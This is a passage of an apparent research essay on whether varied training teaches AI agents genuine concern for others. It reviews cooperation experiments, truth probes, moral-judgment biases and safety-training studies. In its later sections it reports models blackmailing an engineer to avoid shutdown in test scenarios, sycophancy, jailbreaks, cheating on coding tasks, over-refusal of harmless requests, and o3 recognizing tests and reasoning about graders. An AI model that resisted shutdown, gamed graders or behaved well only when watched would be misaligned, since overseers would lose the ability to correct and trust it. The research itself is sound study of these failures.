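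An agent can work well with a stranger without caring about them. Suppose the village AI carries water to a neighbour's house. It may just be good at coordinating, because both earn reward when the tank is full. It may be acting strategically, because neighbours who get water today bring bread tomorrow. Or it may want the neighbour to have water, in which case it would keep carrying it after the neighbour became too ill to bake.

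Suppose that helping costs the AI $c$ and gives the neighbour a benefit $b$, and that with probability $p$ the neighbour returns a favour worth $r$. If the AI gives the neighbour's benefit a weight of $\lambda$ relative to its own, it does best to help when

$$pr+\lambda b>c .$$

A purely strategic AI has $\lambda=0$ and helps only if $pr>c$. To detect concern for others, an experimenter has to test the AI when $pr$ is close to zero and $c$ isn't. If the two players share a single score, the experiment can't separate concern from self-interest, because whatever helps the partner also helps the AI.

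### Relabelling the game

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself, and the copies can develop conventions that nobody else knows. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent in self-play settles on one of the nine full-value levers and always matches its copy. Two agents trained separately have probably settled on different levers, so they will match only about one time in nine. With a stranger, it's better to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out.

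Other-Play leads agents to this choice by randomly relabelling the game for one of the players. It looks for the policy

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\ J\big(\pi^{1},\phi(\pi^{2})\big),$$

where $J$ is the score the two players earn together and $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers of equal value. Hu and colleagues describe the method as a special kind of domain randomization, in which the two players see different versions of the same game.

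Hu and colleagues tested their method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and have to rely on hints. The highest possible score is 25. Swapping the colours of the cards makes no difference to the game, so they randomized the colours. They trained twelve agents with each method and then paired agents that had never played together. Some of the agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

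| Training | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with relabelled colours | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The problem was not visible in the scores with training partners. Relabelling helped a great deal, but the prediction task alone helped slightly more.

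Twenty people from a board game club then played one game with the best relabelled agent and one with an existing self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the relabelled agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This is encouraging, but the relabelled agent had also trained on the prediction task, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference.

These agents learned to avoid arbitrary conventions, which is a coordination skill. Both players always received the same score, so the experiment could not test whether the agents cared about their partners.

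The designer also has to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them instead, along with some equivalences that are not simple relabellings. Finding the symmetries is not enough to learn human customs, though. Nodding and shaking the head are interchangeable ways to say yes among AIs that have never met a human, but not among people who already have a custom, so an AI would still have to learn that custom.

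### Partners with different skills and tastes

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) varied the partner directly, using a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both receive the same reward for each delivery.

The researchers trained 32 agents separately in self-play, starting each from different random settings. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. Then they froze all these copies and trained a new agent to cook with them. The new agent had to adapt because its partners could no longer learn.

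The unskilled partners turned out to be essential. The figures below are average deliveries per episode across five kitchens.

| Partner in the test | Trained only with skilled partners | Trained with skilled and unskilled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 8.6 |

Also varying the partners' network designs gave no further improvement. In a study with 114 people, the agent trained with partners of every skill level delivered more soup than agents trained by the other methods, and people preferred it as a partner.

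An untrained cook can contribute very little, so the agent in the last row did most of the work. Because the agent earned the full reward for every delivery, however little its partner did, its effort need not reflect generosity towards a partner who can't reciprocate.

The partners varied in skill but not in preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is more efficient than tomato soup, so every partner trained in self-play makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might reasonably make tomato soup instead. An agent trained by Strouse's method disrupts that person's plan because none of its training partners made tomato soup. Training never separated helping the partner from making the efficient soup, which is the same gap that leads to goal misgeneralization.

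The paper's remedy is to include partners with varied preferences, even ones that lower the official score. The village AI would also need such partners, or it might help every villager get what most villagers want. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that an agent's behaviour fits its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare.

### Many worlds and few partners

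A designer with limited computing time may have to choose between varying the partners and varying the world. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) tested each kind of variation in four games. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that grow back only if the players leave some nearby apples unpicked. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. The other games were Overcooked and a version of Capture the Flag with two teams of two.

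The researchers varied the world by training agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels, then tested them on 100 new ones. With more training levels, agents performed better on new levels in all four games, and with about 1,000 they did almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In some cases, agents got worse at the levels they had trained on.

To vary their partners, agents trained in groups of up to eight, or up to sixteen in Capture the Flag, on a single level. Larger groups behaved more diversely in every game, as measured by how often two randomly chosen agents would act differently in the same situation. Training in a larger group improved performance in Overcooked and Capture the Flag but had no detectable effect in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation, so partners can evidently differ in ways that don't matter.

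HarvestPatch is the only one of the four environments in which restraint helps the group but hurts the individual. Agents scored highest there when they had trained on one level and played with a group that had trained on 10,000. They scored lowest when they had trained on many levels and joined a group that had trained on one. Training on many levels may have made agents leave more apples for others, or it may just have made them less efficient at picking apples. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing whether the agents still left apples when doing so helped only others.

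Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, made a stronger case for varying the world. They built a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable Overcooked kitchens. Each of their agents trained only with copies of itself, but in a different kitchen each time. Other agents trained in a single kitchen for the same 3 billion steps, some by Strouse's method and some by E3T, which makes the partner act partly at random.

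The agents trained by these two methods scored zero in all 100 new kitchens with new partners. They had learned sequences of movements that worked in one room. The agents trained in many kitchens did much better, even though they had trained only with themselves. Variety in the kitchens probably prevented many of the conventions that make self-play agents fail with new partners, because a convention such as "I take the left side" is useless in a kitchen with no left side.

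Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play in two of the hardest kitchens. Agents trained in many other kitchens, but never in these two, scored higher with people than agents that had trained there by Strouse's method, but lower than E3T agents, which had also trained there. People nevertheless rated the agents trained in many kitchens as the best partners, finding them the most adaptable and the least frustrating. These agents collided with people least often and tended to move out of the way, even when this may have reduced the reward.

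Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned a general norm of avoiding collisions. An agent with no concern for its partner would learn the same norm, because collisions waste both cooks' time in nearly every kitchen, so moving out of the way is not necessarily a sign of consideration. Skill at coordinating again transferred to new people, along with some habits that people like.

### Randomizing how much agents care

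Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, varied something much closer to values. In each training episode, agent $i$ received a mixture of everyone's rewards,

$$\tilde r_i=\sum_j T_{ij}\,r_j ,$$

where the weights $T_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each agent. In some episodes, an agent cared only about itself, and in others it cared about its partner as much as itself or more. Each agent saw a noisy version of the weights and knew how noisy its own information was, but not how much the others knew. It therefore had to work out from its partners' behaviour whether they were friends.

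In the test, Baker switched the sharing off. Every agent earned only its own reward, and knew it.

The simplest game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 0.9. With Baker's payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 2 points and raises the other player's by 4. If the partner reciprocates in the next round, cooperating now brings an expected return of $0.9\times4=3.6$ points, which is more than the 2 points lost, so even a selfish player benefits. Yet agents trained only on their own rewards ended up always defecting, because they never met a partner who reciprocated.

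Agents trained with randomized concern cooperated with each other in the test. They also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned to reciprocate.

Whether partners learned to reciprocate depended on their uncertainty about their relationship. When they received identical information about it, they ended up always defecting. When their information was equally noisy but not identical, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner who always defected. Reciprocity also never emerged when partners shared their rewards equally and knew it for certain.

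In a three-player game, agents learned to use reputations. An agent that had watched another player's earlier games usually cooperated on their first meeting if that player had cooperated with others, and defected if not. Agents succeeded less consistently when they had to build trust with one partner and later distinguish that partner from a defector.

Baker's design separates strategy from concern better than a game with a shared score does, and the agents' behaviour in the test reflected strategy. They had learned when to trust a partner, and they used this skill for their own benefit once the shared rewards were gone. Strategy can also explain why they were fairly cooperative towards the program that always cooperated. They had no way of knowing that it would never punish them for defecting, and in training a partner might well have retaliated.

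In a more elaborate game, Oasis, this kind of cooperation can leave out an agent with nothing to offer. Three agents must eat to survive and can attack each other, but there is only enough food for two. Fewer agents died overall after training with randomized concern than after selfish training, but the deaths became very unequal. In some versions, one agent suffered up to 90% of them because the other two teamed up and kept it away from the food.

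Baker rightly counts this as successful team formation. The same behavior would be a disaster in the village AI, because the excluded agent is the one most in need. Scarcity explains part of the result, since there was not enough for every agent. But the agents could have taken turns, and a group that cared about all its members might have done so. Measuring only average survival would hide the exclusion and lead a designer to conclude that these agents had become kinder.

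### Strangers in familiar worlds

Melting Pot tests how agents behave with unfamiliar players. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) let agents train together in a game with no time limit, then replace some of them with agents the others have not trained with. The original version has 21 games and about 85 such tests, and agents cannot keep learning during a test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the physical world, so the tests isolate the social change. Jha's training instead changed the kitchen and kept the same partner.

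In some tests, unfamiliar agents are a minority, which can show whether a group's cooperation survives a few defectors. In others, they are the majority, and the agent being tested may have to learn their customs.

Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximize their own rewards and others, which they called prosocial, to maximize the group's average reward. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In a game where players do best by hunting a stag together but risk ending up with nothing, they scored as well as selfish agents during training, but when they played with strangers, their scores were much closer to those of random play. They had only met cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, where someone has to leave the berries and clean a river so that more will grow, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

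These scores leave out the strangers' rewards, so an agent that gives up a little reward to get a stranger much more scores lower than one that gives up nothing. Leibo and colleagues reported the strangers' rewards separately for tests in which strangers were the majority, excluding purely competitive games. On average, strangers got higher rewards when they played with prosocial agents. In Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way, strangers gained a great deal, although they shared the gains slightly less equally.

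This experiment comes the closest of the group to showing that concern for others can transfer. The prosocial agents had learned to benefit the players they trained with, and they kept doing so with players they had never met, including some who took advantage of them. But a habit would produce the same result, since an agent that has always cleaned the river will keep cleaning it regardless of who is downstream or whether they need the berries.

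A later contest, in which 23 teams submitted agents to 51 new Melting Pot tests, shows that a cooperation score can easily reward something other than cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to estimate each entry's social abilities from its results on tests that required them. The top entries did especially well on tests that required none of these abilities, and the winning team had written rules by hand for each game. Some lower-scoring entries seemed better at following conventions and reciprocating.

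The estimates are rough because some abilities mattered in only a few tests and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly. Still, someone who chose a training method for the village AI by average score in a contest like this might pick one that taught it very little about other people.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models can enter new social situations without learning new controls, so researchers can vary the situations much more widely. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest with 197 participants in 25 teams. The language-model agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike and negotiated an alliance between two villages. The final tests changed the setting and added unfamiliar characters.

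The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline agent. The agents had the most trouble in situations that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had fitted their designs to those scenarios.

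All the agents used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. The teams wrote code to manage the model's memory and prompts but didn't train the model itself, so the contest tested whether a design transfers rather than whether trained values do.

A better model would not change what the contest measures. Smith and colleagues designed most of the scenarios so that an agent could achieve its own goals only by finding gains for both sides. This is a sensible way to test cooperative skill, but it means a selfish agent and a caring one with the same skill should score about the same.

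Tennant and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simple games of cooperation and defection, using rewards drawn from moral theories. One reward was utilitarian, based on the total benefit to everyone, and another was deontological, based on following a rule. According to *MoralReason* (2025), the models then applied what they had learned to similar games.

This experiment is closer to the village proposal than the contest is, because it rewarded moral behaviour rather than winning. But *MoralReason* points out that the training was long and the test games were much like the training games, so it's hard to tell how far the lesson generalized. A model could do well by learning to choose "cooperate" in any small table of payoffs. To show that it had learned to weigh other people's interests, it would have to weigh them in situations where nobody had labelled the options.

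*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes a more useful test. It puts language models in social dilemmas where a moral norm conflicts with the model's own payoff, and varies both the moral setting and the opponent's behaviour. In the formula above, this makes $c$ larger than $pr$ in at least some cases. The paper also cites earlier work in which moral constraints made models more cooperative but easier to exploit, much like the prosocial agents in Melting Pot. A model that gives up payoff may still be following a rule it associates with the setting, so the test would also need cases where following the rule helps nobody.

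### A stranger who cannot repay

None of the experiments with trained agents isolated the case that matters most for the village AI, a stranger who needs help and can't repay it. The man having a heart attack on the kerb is such a stranger. He also can't punish the AI for walking past, and if the street is empty, nobody else will know that it did.

A simulated version could raise an AI among villagers who remember favours and repay them. One day the AI finds an injured creature of a kind it has never seen, which will leave the village for good once it recovers. No one is watching, and helping means giving up food. Helping will never be repaid, so a purely strategic AI that understands the situation should leave the creature where it is.

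If the AI does help, it may still be acting from habit. Some further cases would distinguish a habit from concern:

| Situation | Strategic AI | AI with a habit of giving food | AI that cares about need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry stranger who can repay | Gives food | Gives food | Gives food |
| Hungry stranger who can't repay, with no witnesses | Keeps the food | Gives food | Gives food |
| The same stranger after a large meal | Keeps the food | Gives food | Keeps the food |
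| Stranger who is trapped and not hungry | Walks on | Gives food | Tries to free them |

The designer would also have to check that the AI understands the situation. An AI that walks past might not have recognized the injury or known how to treat it. To test this, the designer could run a version in which the same creature can repay the AI. If the AI helps only in that version, it knows how to help but lacks concern for the creature. An AI that helps in the original version may not have realized that the creature can't repay it, as with Baker's agents and the program that always cooperated. It would need enough experience of departing strangers to know that they don't come back.

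The experimenter could estimate how much the AI cares by raising the amount it must give up until it stops helping. The formula reduces to $\lambda b>c$ when there is no chance of repayment. If the AI will give up 3 units of its own food, but not 4, to provide a benefit of 10, then $\lambda$ is between 0.3 and 0.4. This figure would be worth comparing across villagers, unfamiliar animals and beings that exist only as text. An AI that had learned to care about need in general should give them similar weights when their needs are similar.

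Many of the tools for this experiment already exist. Melting Pot can measure what happens to strangers, Baker's method can switch off shared rewards, and generators like Jha's can supply unfamiliar worlds. Deciding what to reward during the AI's training is harder. If the designer rewards it for helping every being that can't repay, the test has to use kinds of being and kinds of need that were missing from training. If the designer rewards it only for its own success among villagers who reciprocate, the experiment tests whether concern can grow out of reciprocity, and Oasis is a reason to doubt that it will.

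The test should also continue after the AI first helps someone. Agents in Melting Pot could not learn during a test, so a habit that reduced their reward could not fade. A brain-like AI would keep learning. Suppose it helps a hundred strangers, loses something each time and never gets anything back. It should gradually stop if it helped only because helping used to bring it other rewards, but if it has a drive that makes another being's recovery rewarding in itself, each recovery should strengthen the behaviour.

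## Tests of moral and truth concepts in language models

Language models have learned the concept of consent, at least well enough to discuss it, and it is more abstract than any concept the agents in the cooperation experiments had to learn. Researchers can ask language models thousands of moral questions in an afternoon, and no other AI systems allow tests of moral concepts on this scale.

But a language model learns differently from the village AI. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict text, written mostly by people who already had the concepts. In *post-training*, its developer trains it to behave as a particular kind of assistant. If a language model understands need, that doesn't show that a learner could work out the concept from simulated lives, because people had already worked it out and written it down. We can learn more from the model's failures. If it was trained on discussions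 of consent in novels, court reports and medical guidelines, and its moral judgments still change when someone relabels the options, then even such varied examples were not enough to make those judgments invariant.

Post-training is closer to what the village is for. The model already has the concepts, and training has to attach behaviour to them, which is roughly what Byrnes's Thought Assessors do. We can check whether training attached the behaviour to an abstract property or to the settings it used.

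A model can represent a property internally and judge it correctly when asked, yet fail to act on it. Most of the studies below measure only one of these three abilities.

### A direction for truth

Most research on abstract concepts inside language models concerns truth. As a model processes a statement, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier defined by a direction $w$ in the space of activations. It is trained so that $w\cdot h$ is positive when the activations $h$ come from a true statement and negative when they come from a false one. If a probe trained on statements about geography also works on statements about chemistry, $w$ may be the model's representation of truth. Otherwise, $w$ probably represents something specific to the geography statements.

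Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on one popular dataset. It classified 82% of new examples from that dataset correctly, but only 54% of examples from eight others, where guessing would get 50%. When they trained probes on 41 datasets, accuracy on the same eight rose to about 70%, although these involved kinds of task missing from the training data. Asking the model directly whether an answer was correct was 65% accurate. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800. Similarly, the number of texturings mattered more than the number of images in training Tobin's network.

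Later results seemed to conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but often failed on other tasks, and that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. *Rift* (2026) found that in a small model, a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. However, the test used only twelve facts per subject, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the responses, a shortcut like following a health bar.

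Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) explain much of this disagreement in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The ethical "truths" were short descriptions of acceptable conduct, such as giving a jury correct information. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This suggests that the model represents moral and factual correctness in partly the same way, although most people would agree on the moral examples used.

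The probes failed on two other kinds of lie, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first was flattery. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the instruction. A single probe trained on all the kinds of lie did well on each.

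A general direction for truth existed, but examples of one kind were not enough to find it, which supports the case for varied training. However, the probe handled flattery only after its training included flattery, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may still get past a broadly trained detector.

They also found that the angle between two directions can be misleading. The activations had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lay along fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can agree about those and still look unrelated because of noise in the rest. Their measure of similarity between directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ gives more weight to dimensions that vary:

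$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The 2025 paper's failures of transfer were real, but its right angles are weak evidence that the model has no common representation of truth.

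A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it is applied to. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were almost perfect on simple facts from the fourth layer of a model onwards. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes misclassified almost all negated statements, labelling true ones as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers encode the link between "Paris" and "France" before the model has processed the "not".

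A probe shows what a researcher can read from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. Ying and colleagues tested this in a smaller model by adding truth directions to its activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which tracked truth most widely, lowered it by 0.07. The effects were small, and factual questions may favour directions learned from facts, so I wouldn't conclude that general concepts never influence behaviour.

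Cannell's plan is to connect a drive to a learned circuit. Being able to read the concept from the circuit might be enough for this, even if the agent had never acted on the concept, but the circuit would have to keep tracking that concept once the agent had a reason to act on it. Post-training can change these representations. Probes trained on non-moral truths scored 0.74 on flattery in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

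### Moral judgments and the form of the question

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested whether language models give contradictory moral advice, using dilemmas from psychology and from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For example, if a chatbot tells you not to leave an important call when your roommate has a serious problem, it should not also tell you not to stay on the call.

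Reversing the question in the Reddit dilemmas made little difference to people's answers but a larger difference to those of the four models. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models, which leaned towards "no".

The models also tended to choose inaction. When the altruistic choice required doing nothing, they chose it 99.25% of the time, but when it required acting, they chose it about half the time. People chose it about half the time in both cases. It is harder to call this tendency a mistake about surface features, because many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. In Herd's terms, whether one has to act may be a relevant dimension, unlike the word "no", which is clearly irrelevant.

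Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had two biases in its moral advice that the pretrained version lacked. This suggests that post-training, which was supposed to improve the model's behaviour, introduced them.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models changed their choices when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments did not hold up.

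Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas. Let $p_+$ be how often a model endorses a course of action when endorsing it means answering "yes", and $p_-$ how often it does so when endorsing it means answering "no". Huang separates the model's judgment $z$ from its bias $b$:

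$$z=p_+ + p_- -1,\qquad b=p_+-p_- .$$

If a model endorses an action 90% of the time under the first question and 30% under the second, then $z=0.2$ and $b=0.6$. The model slightly favours the action and is strongly biased towards answering "yes".

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had an average bias of −0.91, close to the most extreme value possible. Most of this was a pull towards the word "no", and the rest came from the order of the options. Turning reasoning on moved the bias 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.6 Luna appeared almost unbiased, at −0.08. But when Huang used neutral labels like A and B and balanced everything else, Luna, also without reasoning, showed a pull of 0.42 towards whichever answer was affirmative, which reversing the question alone would not have revealed.

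The models' underlying judgments were much steadier. Huang also asked them to rate each action on numerical scales, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. On a scale from −1 to 1, the judgments typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between forms of the question. Huang then let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify those decisions. They agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

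The newer models seem to have fairly stable judgments about these dilemmas, but a yes-or-no format can distort those judgments. The distortion was largest where a model was nearly undecided, so a test of easy cases could make a biased model look reliable.

Huang measured judgments, which are evidence that a model has a moral concept but don't show that it acts on one. The stories also stayed the same while the questions changed. To find out whether a model's concept of need tracks need, a researcher would have to keep the need fixed and change the characters, as in the ten thousand villages.

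### Training a model to ignore a cue

Developers can also train for invariance directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question, and the wrapped prompt adds something the model should ignore, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. The model answers the clean prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the wrapped one.

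A second version trains the activations instead of the answers. If $p$ is the clean prompt and $\tilde p$ the wrapped one, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h(\tilde p)-h_0(p)\big\|^2,$$

where $h$ gives the activations of the model in training and $h_0$ those of the original model. The average covers every layer, at the positions where the two prompts end with the same text. This resembles von Kügelgen's objective, but it doesn't need the entropy term, because the original model's activations are a fixed target.

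Irpan and colleagues tested both versions on new questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided that answer.

| Model | Before training | Training on answers | Training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
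| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Both versions clearly helped the four Gemma models, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Gemini had less room to improve. The test used new questions but the same kind of cue as in training, so it doesn't show that a model trained to ignore one kind of pressure will ignore another.

The same method also made Gemini much more resistant to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. Training on answers reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, evidently because the model had become too sensitive to how a request looked. Irpan and colleagues chose this version of the model by a score that balanced safety and helpfulness. Some other settings reduced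 helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

These tests measured behaviour. The two versions produced similar resistance to flattery but changed the model's internals differently. In one Gemma model, training on answers moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, so we can't infer from the improved answers that the model had learned to represent the two prompts similarly.

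The method also depends on the model already behaving well on the clean prompt. Otherwise, training spreads the bad behaviour to more prompts. People still have to choose the cues and, as with randomization, could wrongly include a villager's refusal.

### Safety training in chats and in agent tasks

Language models increasingly send emails, run programs and use other software tools as well as answer questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios that tested this kind of work. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools.

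The researchers concluded that this training had left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. A name is clearly a nuisance feature, yet in one test the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first tried training the model on situations very similar to the tests. They then tried quite different training data: chats in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved across three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

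| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| A similar amount, with more reasoning about ethics in the replies | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the latter | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of ethical advice to users | About 1% |

Training on advice changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself and improved its results on a broader assessment. This is good evidence that training on moral judgment can affect conduct in a different setting. But variety may not be the reason, because the quality of the reasoning apparently mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the advice data, a model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

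In another experiment, closer to domain randomization, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and longer, more varied background instructions. Adding these chats to the training data produced a small but significant improvement in the agent tests. Some of the new instructions described situations in which a harmful request might be acceptable, so the changes were not limited to irrelevant details.

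What a model learns before its safety training also affects the values it adopts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents discussing how an AI should behave, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been given beforehand. The examples were compatible with more than one set of values, just as the cheese in the corner was compatible with more than one goal.

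In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that narrow training transferred broadly. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. The conversations covered twelve fields, including law, education and engineering. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

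A model trained only on conversations about health did better than the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests. These included tests of deception and of cheating on impossible programming tasks, so the health training had also changed how the model wrote code.

The reward was essential. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. This is a problem for plans that rely on variety alone. An AI trained in ten thousand simulated villages with a poor reward might learn nothing about consent. It might learn quite a lot from one village with a good reward if it already understood consent from human text, but a brain-like AI would not start with that understanding.

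Both companies tested how models behave, mostly their own. Neither set of results establishes that a concept of honesty or fairness inside the model caused the improvement. A model might also behave better because it has learned what graders reward or recognizes that it is being tested, though these explanations would need their own evidence.

Good conduct might also transfer less well than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared learners that imitated a safe teacher with learners that imitated one who ignored safety. Both found the training tasks similarly easy, but the learners with the safe teacher had considerably more trouble with new tasks. The paper attributes this partly to the complicated relationship between a task and the safe way to do it, and warns that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough. For instance, moving an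 unconscious person is right in a burning house but may be dangerous after a fall. An AI that had learned to care about the person would still have to work out which situation it was in.

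## Evidence that varied training can teach test recognition and reward-seeking

Training in many worlds favours whatever behaviour earns reward in all of them. The designer of the ten thousand villages hopes the AI will learn concern for need, since faces, voices and customs all vary between villages. But every village is a simulation in which a program scores the AI. The AI could learn to help people only where the world looks artificial, or to work out what the program counts and do that.

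A designer can add puppets to expose an AI that moves toward round heads. But the designer can't use a simulated village to expose an AI that behaves well only in simulations, or a village with a correct reward to expose an AI that seeks the reward itself. Both AIs would have zero regret in every village, so a search for high-regret villages would not reveal either problem.

### Behaving well only in tests

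*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing or training it. This recognition is not harmful by itself. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, turned the cube better because it inferred which simulator it was in. The danger is that an AI may come to behave differently when it thinks someone is testing or training it.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examines the written reasoning of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, in versions saved during capabilities training. This is reinforcement learning meant to make the model better at tasks, and it came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no alignment scenarios. The share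 stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, so the model had not simply begun to call everything an alignment test.

They also counted *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story, such as wondering whether a hidden script will check the answer. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. In one scenario it rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

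The true rates could be higher, because these figures cover only what the model wrote down, and during training o3 began to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers had to read a great deal by hand to notice this.

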